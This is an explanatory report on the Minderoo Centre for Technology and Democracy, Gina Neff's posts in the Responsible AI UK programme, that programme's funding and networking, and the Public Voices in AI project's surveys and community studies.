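# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and Gina Neff's role in Responsible AI UK

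## The Cambridge centre, the national programme and Neff's posts in both

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge, funded by a private foundation. Its staff study how digital technology affects democracy, working life and the environment. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a national programme, led from the University of Southampton, that researches artificial intelligence, gives grants to other researchers and tries to connect the many groups working in the field. It is funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research.

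The sociologist Gina Neff is executive director of the centre and deputy chief executive of RAi UK. She has been part of the programme's leadership since UKRI announced it in June 2023. Cambridge is also one of the universities in the consortium behind RAi UK.

### The centre

The centre opened formally in September 2021. It was the first member of the Tech Impact Network, an international group of research centres funded by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. The centre's *Annual report 2021-2022* gives its aim as "democratic accountability over the increasing power of tech across the globe". In that first year, eight people worked there on public understanding of digital technology, the future of work, the environmental cost of computing, and trust. The centre calls itself independent, but a foundation executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, sat on its advisory board alongside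 academics and journalists.

From the start the centre worked with legislators as well as publishing research. In October 2021 it ran a two-hour workshop with the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. Thirty-two people from the committee, the regulator Ofcom, government, companies, charities and universities discussed "safety by design", the idea that a service should have protections built in from the outset. The centre then sent the committee written evidence, and says the committee's report included many of its recommendations. UKRI was soon looking for people with this kind of experience.

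For almost five years the centre was based in CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Neff's university post was there too, and an older Magdalene College profile, *Professor Gina Neff*, lists her as CRASSH's Director of Research. On 20 July 2026 the centre moved to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works with companies and policymakers. The Minderoo Foundation supported the move with a new £3 million gift over three years. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026) said the centre would help businesses "navigate the AI transition", and Neff called the new home "another avenue for us to translate research into impact".

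The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy now has a more commercial audience than when it began, but its stated concerns have changed less. On its home page, which in November 2026 still placed it within CRASSH, the centre criticises business models that put data extraction and profit ahead of safety and human rights. Its current themes are rights and accountability, fair and sustainable transitions in work and the economy, and the protection of democracy. The July announcement mentions future work on responsible AI and business but not RAi UK, and the £3 million is separate from the programme's spending.

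### The programme and its partners

RAi UK began as the winning bid in a competition. UKRI's call for applications, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, closed on 23 February 2023 and offered a single award. UKRI said its research councils were already funding work on the subject, but piecemeal. It wanted a leadership team that would join this work up, advise government and award funding of its own. It suggested spending roughly a third of the money on the leadership team and its research, a third on research led by the consortium, and a third on wider participation through small competitions and work with other organisations. UKRI also warned that a bid would not be competitive unless it represented a large cross-section of the AI research then being funded. It expected team members to already have strong relationships with senior people in government.

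These terms largely explain the shape of the consortium. Its principal investigator and chief executive is Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton who researches energy systems and disaster management. The other universities are Cambridge, Glasgow, Nottingham, Swansea, King's College London, University College London and Queen's University Belfast, so all four nations of the UK have a member. The programme started on 1 May 2023. UKRI announced the award on 14 June, during London Tech Week, and funds it through its Technology Missions Fund and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The programme is still running, and the Responsible AI UK home page lists events up to March 2027.

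### What "responsible AI" means here

One of the first tasks UKRI set the winner of its call was to work out what "responsible and trustworthy" means and how the meaning varies between disciplines and sectors. In the call, UKRI identified a need for AI that reflects values such as fairness, protects privacy, limits unjust bias, is reliable and secure, and is understandable to the people it affects. It also distinguished "responsible and trustworthy" AI from "responsible research and innovation", an older phrase for the checks that apply to research in any discipline.

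At the launch, Ramchurn argued in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) that technical safety and accountability are not enough, because people will trust AI only if its effects on users' wellbeing, their rights and wider society are also understood. He added that AI "won't threaten humanity", which set the programme somewhat apart from AI safety researchers who worry about catastrophe. That gap has since narrowed. According to Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Ramchurn was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts assessed the risks of advanced AI.

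Responsible AI UK's *Guiding Principles* describes the goal as AI that is "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". Most of the rest is about how RAi UK itself should act. It should bring organisations together and not compete with them, mix disciplines, anticipate unintended consequences and explain its funding decisions. An outsider could use these principles to judge how RAi UK behaves as a funder, but they would be little help in deciding whether a particular hiring tool or medical chatbot counts as responsible.

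The call also has economic aims, which the centre's founding aims do not include. UKRI wanted greater public acceptance of AI and faster adoption by business, among other results, by the end of the award. The centre was set up to hold technology to democratic account, yet it, or at least its director, joined a programme whose funder hopes that people will use more AI. UKRI reasons that AI will not reach its full potential without public trust, and on that view accountability and wider use support each other. The two aims conflict if trust rises faster than the systems improve, which is presumably why the principles include both "trustworthy" and "trusted".

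### Why the official figures differ

Official pages give at least four different figures for RAi UK's budget. The most common is £31 million, which comes from UKRI's June 2023 announcement, *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. The funding call had offered at most £25 million, "at 80% full economic cost". Full economic cost is the total cost of a research project to a university, including overheads, and UKRI's standard policy is to pay 80% of it. If £25 million is 80%, the total is £31.25 million. The £31 million is therefore very probably the full cost of the programme, with the universities paying about £6 million of it. UKRI's announcement does not explain this, and its statement that £31 million "has been awarded" suggests that UKRI is providing all of it.

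In May 2024 UKRI committed a further £4 million to RAi UK's three largest grants, the Keystone projects, and to two additional Satellite projects, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Added to the £31 million, this makes the £35 million given in *Vision to Reality* (2024), Responsible AI UK's first annual report. Magdalene College gives £30 million, which could be £31 million rounded down, or the £25 million plus the optional later £5 million mentioned in the call.

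Such arithmetic does not produce the £33 million given in Queen Mary University of London's *Digital Environment Research Institute welcomes two new professors*, and no published explanation for that figure has turned up. RAi UK is most safely described as a £31 million programme that grew to about £35 million.

The call set the programme's dates as 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, one month short of five years, and King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* calls it a five-year programme. UKRI wrote in May 2024 that it "will run for four years", but may have been counting only the time left, which was then three years and eleven months.

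### Neff's titles in RAi UK

Neff's first role was to "direct the strategy group for RAI UK", according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Cambridge academics join consortium to develop trustworthy and secure AI* (2023), published on 14 June, which did not describe what the group would do. The first annual report, published eighteen months later, does not mention a strategy group in its account of how the programme works. In that account, an Executive Management Team chaired by Tom Rodden, a computer scientist at Nottingham, sets the strategy. It is unclear whether this team replaced Neff's group or is the same body under another name.

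Neff became deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK at some point in the fifteen months after the launch, apparently without public notice, and held the post by September 2024. Responsible AI UK's leadership page still listed her under that title in May 2026, and the title also appears in the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff*. The published material does not set out a deputy chief executive's duties. Responsible AI UK's 2025 annual report names her as a co-author of its responses to two government consultations, one on copyright and one on a tool to help organisations manage AI, but does not link that work to the post.

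Neff's remaining title, Chair of the Ecosystem Coordination Group, is harder to date. Responsible AI UK's page *Professor Gina Neff* exists in two versions with the same biography, one giving her that title and the other calling her deputy chief executive officer. Neither is dated, but both mention a professorship that she took up in 2024, so the version calling her chair was still online after she had become deputy chief executive. The annual report names a chair for four of the five "pillars" of RAi UK's work, but for the fifth, Ecosystem Coordination, it lists only a deputy chair, Jack Stilgoe of University College London. Most likely, Neff held both posts at once and the list gave only the senior one.

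This role has the best-documented remit of all Neff's roles. Responsible AI UK uses "ecosystem" to mean the universities, companies, public bodies and charities that work on responsible AI, and it gives the pillar the job of drawing a fragmented field together and connecting the national investments in it. The University of Southampton's *AI UK*, a summary of the original grant, describes a similar strand with wider powers to choose the programme's themes, form partnerships with business and government, and suggest corrections to national policy. There is no record of how much of that remit passed to Neff's group. By 2026 the pillar was still on Responsible AI UK's page about all five pillars, but it was no longer in the website's menu, which still listed the other four.

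### Posts outside the programme

Neff is also Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, in its Digital Environment Research Institute. The university announced the appointment on 13 September 2024, the best available date for its start. She remained director of the Cambridge centre. Queen Mary is not one of the consortium's core universities, though her colleague there, Maria Liakata, leads one of the Keystone projects. The grant for that project was public four months before Neff's appointment.

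Her other relevant post is at the Digital Good Network, a research network at the University of Sheffield with funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. RAi UK and Cambridge both call her an associate director. Queen Mary University of London says she "co-directs" the network, which sounds more senior but is probably loose wording. The network shared in the £750,000 grant for Public Voices in AI, one of the two Satellite projects, so Neff has a connection to that project independent of Cambridge.

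### How the two bodies are connected

The June 2023 announcements make the connection sound broader than later documents do. The centre wrote that it was joining the consortium, and the University of Cambridge wrote that "researchers" from the centre were part of it, but both named only Neff. The member lists from King's College London and the University of Southampton include the University of Cambridge but not the centre.

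RAi UK's first annual report lists fifteen early-career researchers on the programme: eight at Nottingham, five at Southampton and two at King's. None is at Cambridge, and Neff is the only member of the leadership team with a Cambridge post. So the formal tie is between the university and the programme, and in practice it consists largely of Neff's job. Neither the centre nor RAi UK is part of the other, but the centre benefits from having its director near the top of a national programme, and RAi UK gains someone with a record in policy work.

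Funding would be the firmest evidence of a closer tie, but no record has been found of RAi UK money going to the centre or its staff. Some may still have done so, because the call allowed bidders to charge for the leadership team's time, and part of Neff's Cambridge salary could have come from the grant. A consortium member's share could also be large. King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) put the college's share at £5 million of the £31 million and named four academics who would work on the programme. Cambridge's announcement of the same day gave no figure.

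Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who sat on the centre's advisory board in its first year, leads the other Satellite project, a study of responsible AI and productivity funded by RAi UK. UKRI records the £650,000 award as going to The Productivity Institute, where Coyle is a director, not to the centre.

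## Building a national network for responsible AI research

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) started from the view that people working on responsible AI in Britain had too little contact with one another. In its first annual report, it called their community "noticeably fragmented" and said its purpose was "to convene, not to compete".

That is a difficult promise for a funder to keep. Responsible AI UK had to ask researchers to share their ideas and then turn most of them down. It acknowledges in its guiding principles that it spends most of its budget and time on funding, "a process that creates winners and losers".

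### The coordination pillar and the working groups

RAi UK's Ecosystem Coordination Pillar, which Neff appears to have chaired, was responsible for connecting the field. RAi UK also lists the pillar among the experts whose views shaped its early funding calls.

Beyond that, it is hard to find anything the pillar did on its own. The other four pillars each set out priorities for 2024/25 in the first annual report, but this one did not. Other teams also did much of the work its name suggests. The public engagement pillar led the networking events. Joel Fischer, a computer scientist at Nottingham, led a group of early-career researchers whose tasks included mapping the field and preventing duplicated effort. RAi UK first called this group's programme the Coordinating Keystone and later renamed it Cornerstone.

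The pillar may no longer exist as a separate team. RAi UK's 2025 annual report does not name it, though a timeline in the report has the looser heading "Ecosystems Engagement". One RAi UK page from 2026 still lists a deputy chair for the pillar, so most likely the posts remain but the pillar has no programme of its own.

RAi UK also set up four working groups for specialists. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, led one on defence, security and the courts. Its members shared the problem of how to present a probability to people making sensitive decisions. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for AI, led a group on law and governance, and Jack Stilgoe, the coordination pillar's deputy chair, led one on public dialogue.

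The fourth group, on health and social care, is the best documented. Its chair is Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon at King's College London. The group ran a symposium for 130 people in June 2024 and recruited "AI Champions", who promote responsible use of AI within their own NHS organisations. RAi UK counted more than 60 of them in 2025. By 2026 this was the only working group in the menu of the Responsible AI UK website. RAi UK said in 2025 it was developing new groups on transport and on defence and security, which suggests Calder's earlier group had lapsed.

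### From town halls to research themes

In 2023 RAi UK held four open town halls, in London in June, Belfast and Glasgow in September, and Cardiff in October. About a hundred people joined the London meeting. RAi UK also reports 22 roundtables with universities, companies, charities and government. Sixteen were in Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023).

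RAi UK says that three research themes came out of these discussions:

- which principles would give organisations, their customers and the wider economy confidence in AI
- how to make AI benefit people while keeping harm to a minimum
- how law and regulation can protect users and give certainty to international trade.

These themes are so broad that few proposals on responsible AI would fall outside them. They may well reflect what people said, but the annual report doesn't record the discussions or the ideas that RAi UK left out. According to the report, the town halls were popular with academics "eager to hear how the programme would support researchers", so many of the people advising RAi UK on what to fund probably hoped to apply for the money.

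### The Keystone projects

The themes became the basis of RAi UK's largest funding call, which opened on 30 November 2023. Each Keystone project had to address one theme and could receive between £2 million and £3.5 million. Teams had until 15 December to declare that they would apply, and the winners had to start work by 1 May 2024.

Such a tight timetable favours people who already work together, which is awkward in a scheme for building new connections. Two rules worked against this advantage. Researchers could be named on only one proposal, according to RAi UK's *Keystone Projects*, and UKRI would invite only one full application from any institution.

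Three projects won a total of £10.5 million, each receiving close to the maximum grant. The same money could have funded five smaller projects. Glasgow, Northumbria and Queen Mary lead the three projects. Only Glasgow belongs to the RAi UK consortium, so the largest grants reached beyond the founding universities.

**PHAWM** (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) develops software that lets people without a background in AI check an AI system for harm. Simone Stumpf leads it at Glasgow. Her team worked with 17 patients, teachers and parents and with 96 cultural heritage professionals. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" because "event" also covers good outcomes. By October 2025, the team had released a first version with open code.

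**PROBabLE Futures** follows the output of AI tools through the criminal justice system. A facial recognition match is only a probability, but that uncertainty can be lost as the result passes from police to prosecutors and courts. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria, leads the project. Her team has produced a responsible AI checklist for policing and brought together studies of mock trials that involved uncertain AI evidence.

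**AdSoLve** tests large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for use in medicine and law, and looks for technical ways to correct their weaknesses. Maria Liakata leads it at Queen Mary. In its 2025 annual report, Responsible AI UK said that three NHS trusts had piloted the project's toolkit, and reported a 15% fall in identified demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI output. The rise in confidence is an improvement only if the tools are reliable enough to justify it. These figures are the most precise results RAi UK gives for any Keystone project, but it does not explain how the team measured them or how many clinicians took part.

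### Who applied and where the money went

RAi UK received more than 370 applications in its first year and had 23 projects under way by the end of it. It reported distributing £14.6 million, though the foreword to the same report gives the figure as "over £15m" and the introduction as "over £17 million". The higher figures may include six projects on AI skills that started later.

| Type of project | Number | Funding | Purpose |
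|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 3 | £10.5 million | Large research projects lasting up to four years |
| Impact accelerator | 7 | £1.8 million | Turning existing research into tools, standards or guidance |
| Satellite | 2 | £1.4 million | Studies of public voices and of productivity |
| International partnership | 11 | About £0.9 million | Joint work with research centres abroad |

The last amount is the remainder of the £14.6 million, assuming that total covers all four types. On that basis, the Keystone projects received 72% of the money, and the international partnerships, which made up almost half of the projects, received about 6%.

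RAi UK funded 23 projects from just over 370 applications, a success rate of about 6%. The international call made 11 awards from 78 bids, or 14%, while the other schemes together funded 12 projects from roughly 290 applications, or about 4%. These figures are rough. RAi UK's timeline shows no open call for the two Satellite projects, so they may not have faced competition. The application total may also include bids for the skills projects, or short expressions of interest that never became full proposals.

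RAi UK takes the number of applications as a sign that its calls were popular, and they clearly were. But a low success rate does not show that the best proposals won, or that the network helped the other 350 or so teams, who spent time on failed bids.

Later funding rounds have been much smaller. In February 2026, 11 institutions shared £200,000 in collaboration grants, according to the University of Warwick's *Supporting the UK’s mission for advanced research in responsible AI* (2026). That averages about £18,000 each, enough to start a collaboration but not to employ a researcher for a year.

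### Cambridge's part in the network

Cambridge is linked to RAi UK through Diane Coyle's Satellite project on productivity as well as through the centre. The university's Bennett Institute for Public Policy worked on the one-year study with The Productivity Institute and the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence. According to RAi UK, the researchers asked who gains from AI, who bears the costs, and which incentives, business models and regulations would encourage responsible use. They planned a database of AI use across the economy and closer studies of policing and social care.

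The team started from the hypothesis that trustworthy AI offers the UK its best chance of achieving social benefit, economic growth and commercial success together. UKRI hopes for much the same from the whole programme, so evidence against the hypothesis would be particularly useful. In its 2025 report, RAi UK says the team has analysed AI use across economic sectors, but it does not give the findings.

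Cambridge also has a researcher on PROBabLE Futures, according to RAi UK (2025). Neff is not on that team, Coyle's team, or any of the other 21 projects in the first annual report.

The published documents link Neff to the leadership of the network but give few details. In the centre's November 2023 article, she appears as director of RAi UK's strategy group and credits "the RAI team" with connecting researchers. The University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) has the same title and opening and came out six days later, so the text was probably a shared press release rather than the centre's account of its own work. Neff may have had a large say in the themes and funding calls, but the documents do not attribute any particular decision to her. They also do not link the centre, as an organisation, to running a town hall, a funding call or a project.

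### The UK AI Research Symposium

RAi UK's largest attempt to bring researchers together is an annual conference, the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS). RAi UK and two of UKRI's national AI research hubs organised the first one, held at Northumbria University on 8 and 9 September 2025. According to the annual report, 340 people from 59 institutions attended, although the figure in RAi UK's press release was 350. Participants presented more than 50 papers and 100 posters.

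Half of those attending were postdoctoral researchers or students, and 8% came from industry. The organisers accepted contributions only from people directly funded by UKRI's AI investments, partly to manage demand, according to UKAIRS's *Call for contributions*. The event therefore connected people who already shared a funder. This partly addressed the original complaint, because UKRI had been funding AI research piecemeal, but it did little for researchers outside that funding.

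James Dracott, who is responsible for AI at one of UKRI's research councils, praised the event, and RAi UK has published two versions of his comment. In the press release, he welcomes the effect that "this research", meaning the work of everyone at the symposium, is having on the adoption of AI. In the annual report, "this research" is replaced with "research in responsible AI", which credits RAi UK's own field.

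The second symposium took place at the University of Edinburgh on 24 and 25 November 2026. This time researchers from any UK university could submit work, according to UKAIRS's *Call for Submissions*. UKAIRS's programme had 12 sessions of research talks, on subjects from heart monitoring to materials science. One session had responsible AI in its title and another had trustworthy AI. The programme does not list Neff or identify any speaker as coming from Cambridge. By early December UKAIRS had marked the symposium as a past event, but no attendance figure or account of its results had appeared.

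The symposium's hosts in Edinburgh offer a little evidence that RAi UK's meetings have led to lasting contact. In April 2024 RAi UK brought together more than 80 people from UKRI's new AI hubs and doctoral training centres. Themis Prodromakis attended for the APRIL hub, which works on AI for electronics, and spoke about all the hubs working together. Two and a half years later his hub co-hosted the symposium, according to the APRIL AI Hub's *UKAIRS 2026* (2026). UKRI funds both RAi UK and the hub, and might have brought them together anyway.

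### Evidence that the network works

Most of RAi UK's evidence of success consists of counts. The main figures in the 2025 report come from Researchfish, a system in which UK grant holders report their own results. They include 157 publications, 103 collaborations and partnerships, 432 engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy. RAi UK also says it has "engaged" 236 companies, 108 universities, 37 non-governmental organisations and 35 government agencies, but does not explain what it counts as engagement. It gives two figures for further funding won by its researchers, £1.9 million in one place and an estimate of at least £3 million in another. By 20 November 2026 the RAi UK website listed 345 publications.

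The programme's many papers and partnerships do not show that the field has become less fragmented, because ordinary research grants also produce them. A better test would be whether researchers from different universities and disciplines work together more often than they did before 2023. RAi UK could also ask unsuccessful applicants what they gained from the network. Neither annual report includes such a comparison or cites an outside evaluation.

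One weakness of the consortium model is that the people running the programme also work on projects it funds. The first annual report lists at least five members of the leadership in project teams. Calder is on PROBabLE Futures, for example, and Fischer, who then chaired the pillar that coordinated the funding calls, is on an international partnership with the University of Texas. This is not evidence of favouritism. The field is small, UKRI had asked for a consortium that represented much of it, and RAi UK says it used peer reviewers and mixed panels. But the annual report does not explain how leaders with an interest in a bid stayed out of the decision, and refers readers to the website for its procedures.

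RAi UK has used "sandpits", intensive workshops in which researchers form teams and design projects together, to create collaborations in the UK and with a research centre in India. Its early-career researchers began reviewing sandpits after feedback that such formats can exclude people.

The grant is due to end in March 2028. In the 2025 report, RAi UK sets out aims for 2026, including more start-up companies and a trial of responsible AI in an NHS care system, but does not say who would pay for the network after the grant ends. The symposium may be the easiest part to keep going, since other UKRI-funded groups have already shown they can host it.

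## Public Voices in AI: bringing the public into decisions about AI

Public Voices in AI, one of RAi UK's two Satellite projects, ran from April 2024 to March 2025. RAi UK's network mainly connects researchers, but this project was about what people outside the network think of AI and how much say they have in decisions about it.

### Who ran the project

Helen Kennedy, a professor at the University of Sheffield and director of the Digital Good Network, led the project with support from her colleague Ros Williams. Their partners were University College London, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and a small research company, Elgon Social Research. The University of Sheffield's announcement, *New UKRI project aims to ensure that public voices are front and centre*, put the funding at £850,000, which is £100,000 more than the RAi UK grant. The difference may have come from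 BRAID, another publicly funded programme on responsible AI, which paid for the Ada Lovelace Institute's share of the community studies.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy was not a partner in Public Voices in AI. Neff is not among the 18 team members listed in the credits for the project's film on the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* page. Her posts at RAi UK and the Digital Good Network could have given her some influence over the project, but there is no record that she used it.

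Neff's only recorded contribution is a comment on the project's findings, apparently made when the team presented them in Parliament on 26 March 2025. Susan Oman, who led the project's review of existing evidence, reports the comment in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*. Oman gives Neff's titles at Queen Mary and RAi UK but not her Cambridge title.

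Jack Stilgoe, who led RAi UK's working group on public dialogue, had a more direct role. He was on the Public Voices in AI team and co-wrote its survey of AI researchers. It is unclear how much the working group did separately from the project.

### What existing research says about public opinion

Oman and Sara Cannizzaro, a postdoctoral researcher, reviewed 320 pieces of evidence on how people see and experience AI. Reviewers usually search databases for keywords and then discard studies that do not meet a set standard, such as a representative sample. In *Assuring Inclusive AI* (2025), Oman objects that this tends to remove small participatory studies and so pushes marginalised people further out of the evidence. Her team searched more widely. The conference abstract *Public voices in AI* describes a plan to search academic and non-academic writing and then trace the sources cited there.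 The team recorded who carried out and paid for each study, whom the researchers questioned and how.

The main finding was that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find a positive public, while critics tend to find a worried one. Neff called the two sides "the builders and the blockers" and suggested looking for a productive way past the division. Oman argued that a way past it would come from letting people say when the evidence leaves them out or misrepresents them.

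Oman concludes that researchers' motives and methods affect their results. Another possible explanation is that critics choose to study policing, where people have more to fear, and enthusiasts choose medicine. Oman says the pattern also holds within individual subjects, such as facial recognition and health, which would count against that explanation, but she gives no figures. Her conclusion also applies to her own project, which started from the premise that listening to the public improves AI.

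The review also found what Oman calls "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a particular group to give an impression of acceptance. In her example, researchers reported that black women supported using AI in breast cancer diagnosis, but they had questioned only black women and worded the questions in a way that made this result easy to reach. Other researchers collected information on age or ethnicity but never checked whether the groups had different opinions.

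### What AI researchers think

The project included a nationally representative survey of 3,513 members of the public and a survey of AI researchers. For the researcher survey, the team at University College London compiled a list of 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The analysed responses came from 4.3% of those invited.

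More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and the survey was only in English. People who care about the social effects of AI may also have been more willing to answer. The results are good evidence of the range of opinion among researchers, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The team expected researchers and the public to have very different opinions, and they did on the benefits of AI. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same three main harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

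The most widely publicised result came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk, the possibility of advanced AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety researchers' focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

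The 3% figure does not justify so strong a conclusion. A respondent whose main worry is misinformation may still think there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and the question would not show it. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for asking 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, but that question did measure how likely they thought it was. The result also depends on the categories, because worries about keeping AI under control and in line with human values were counted separately, at 4.0%. Together the two categories cover up to 7.4% of answers, slightly more than worries about jobs. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The answers also date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

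The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, says that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they are more open to public involvement once a technology is in use than when people are deciding what to build. The report also says researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing public mistrust to a lack of knowledge.

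The answers to the open question fit this description. About 200 researchers were most worried that non-experts misunderstand AI, while only about four (0.1%) were most worried that the public has too little say in how AI is governed. The survey also found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. That is a problem for Public Voices in AI, because much of what it produced was social science meant for these researchers.

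### The community studies

The Ada Lovelace Institute held in-depth discussions with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton in London about what "public good" means and whether AI could contribute to it. Local people acted as community researchers, providing meeting places and contacts with groups that AI research often misses.

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports that participants accepted that AI matters to the economy but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They put more weight on fairness, social connection and good public services. They doubted that a programme would do much good if it began with AI and then looked for social problems to solve. This differs from UKRI's hope that trustworthy AI will lead to faster adoption. Participants also wanted more local control, since people in Belfast and Brixton may reasonably want different things.

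Researchers at the institute drew up four expectations from these discussions and developed them with participants at a final workshop:

- AI should be fair, centred on people and supportive of their talents.
- It should care for human and community needs.
- It should be ambitious and take account of children and future generations.
- Organisations should use it with consideration, and only where it is necessary and effective.

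Few developers would object to the first three. The fourth is more demanding, because it would rule out some products that work well but that nobody needs. Forty-seven people cannot represent the country, so the study's value is in the reasons they gave. A national survey can measure how many people are uncomfortable with facial recognition, for example, but is less good at showing how their experience of the police affects that view.

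### The People's Advisory Panel

Six members of the public advised the project. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, recruited them and ran six online meetings between July 2024 and February 2025. All six had taken part in public engagement on AI before, so they could contribute quickly, but they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

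The panel discussed which uses of AI the survey should cover and which communities were missing from the proposed local projects. Oman credits the panel's advice for the decision to publish the evidence review as a webtoon, a comic strip designed for phones. In November 2024, officials from DSIT, the government's technology department, asked the panel for its views on early designs for a "digital centre of government", according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*.

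Five of the members later co-wrote Connected by Data's article *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025). They called for a national programme of education about AI and were particularly concerned about the use of AI in schools. The year had made some of them more optimistic about AI and others more worried. They also argued that people have a real choice about AI only if they can decline to take part.

### The community fund

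RAi UK said that up to £195,000 would go to projects with people harmed by AI or overlooked by AI research. Action Together, which supports charities, advertised the call for applications as offering £170,000 in grants of up to £50,000, with four to six projects expected to receive funding. The work had to take place between 1 September and 31 December 2024. Four months is a short time to win people's trust and carry out research with them, and *Co-Producing AI* (2025) identifies short or one-off engagement as a common weakness of participatory work on AI.

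One grant went to the Migrants' Rights Network, a charity that held workshops and interviews with people seeking asylum in London and the south of England. Most were content for AI to make the system more efficient or consistent, but not to make the final decision. A minority opposed any use of it. The charity's *AI Under Watch* quotes one participant as saying, "My destiny should not be left to AI."

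Participants also reported many errors in names, dates of birth and interview transcripts, and great distress over long waits. Not all of these problems come from AI, but AI software that relies on a faulty transcript will repeat its mistakes. The charity turned its findings into a guide, in five languages, that explains how people can request their own records. It struggled to get information from the Home Office, which was concerned that disclosure could affect immigration controls.

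### How much power people have: the example of delivery riders

Reema Patel of Elgon Social Research wrote the project's framework for involving the public, which comes with a workbook that organisations can use to assess themselves. It arranges ways of involving people on a scale from low to high power and applies them to different stages of AI development. As Responsible AI UK's *Public Voices in AI* explains, it draws on two older scales. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, devised the first in 1969: a ladder that rises from manipulation to citizen control. The second comes from the International Association for Public Participation and has five levels, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) also uses:

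- **Inform:** people receive information.
- **Consult:** people give their views, and the organisation decides.
- **Involve:** the organisation works with people throughout and takes their concerns into account.
- **Collaborate:** people help to develop the options and choose between them.
- **Empower:** people make the final decision.

The project also supported the Workers' Observatory, which brings gig workers together with organisers and researchers in Edinburgh. In late 2024, about twenty food delivery riders, most of them from an Indian background, spent two days in workshops on how delivery platforms use algorithms to manage them.

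The riders were particularly concerned about pay. By their account, a platform first offers a delivery at or just below the lowest fee it expects a rider to accept, then raises the offer until someone takes it. Riders have less than a minute to decide, and do not know whether accepting a low fee will bring them worse offers later. They can only infer how the system works, because the platforms keep the algorithm secret.

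The riders then helped to write a survey and took it to other riders on the streets. Xabier Villares (2024) describes in *Self-Organising Workers in the Gig Economy* how people lost earnings when they stopped to fill it in, and how security guards confronted the riders handing it out. In *Observations on Gig Worker Organising*, Villares, a Deliveroo rider, reports that average pay was well below the minimum wage and that 90% of respondents said the work caused them physical pain, but does not say how many people responded. The riders also founded a group, the Riders Observatory and Organising Movement, which has Villares as its secretary and was still meeting in 2025.

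How much power the riders had depends on the decision:

| Decision | Who made it | The riders' part | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the survey should ask | Riders, organisers and researchers | Helped to write it | Collaborate |
| Whether to start a new group | Riders | Made the decision | Empower |
| How to respond to complaints about e-bikes | Edinburgh City Council | The Observatory put their case to councillors | Consult |
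| How the algorithm sets pay | Delivery platforms | None | Below inform |

An organisation could honestly rate this project high on the scale because the riders had a great deal of control over the research, even though they had none over the algorithm they were researching. A level on the scale therefore means little unless the organisation says which decision it applies to. The workbook is also weaker if organisations use it alone, because they would be assessing themselves.

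### The risk of token participation

Critics of public participation worry that it can make a decision look legitimate without changing it. Arnstein counted consultation as a form of tokenism when nothing guarantees that the people in charge will act on what they hear. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, notes that the most powerful party often determines the outcome, and cites the researcher Alex Ahmed's warning that participation can weaken protest by giving people symbolic power instead of real power. On this view, a company that holds a symbolic workshop may be worse than one that holds none, because the people who attended are less likely to organise against it.

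People who worked on Public Voices in AI largely accept the criticism. Tim Davies, who led Connected by Data's work with the advisory panel, wrote with others that bad participation is worse than none. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) say in *Participatory AI* that the remedy is to aim participation at something specific that the public could change, such as a model, a standard, a regulation or the use of a particular system. They also want to protect the rights that let workers and campaigners apply pressure from outside.

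Oman proposes using AI assurance, the checks an organisation uses to show that its system is trustworthy. If those checks required evidence from the people a system affects, developers would have a practical reason to listen to them. She points to the European Union's AI Act, which from February 2025 required organisations to make sure their staff understood AI systems and considered the people the systems would be used on. But staff can consider people without consulting them, so this requirement gives the public much less power than Oman wants.

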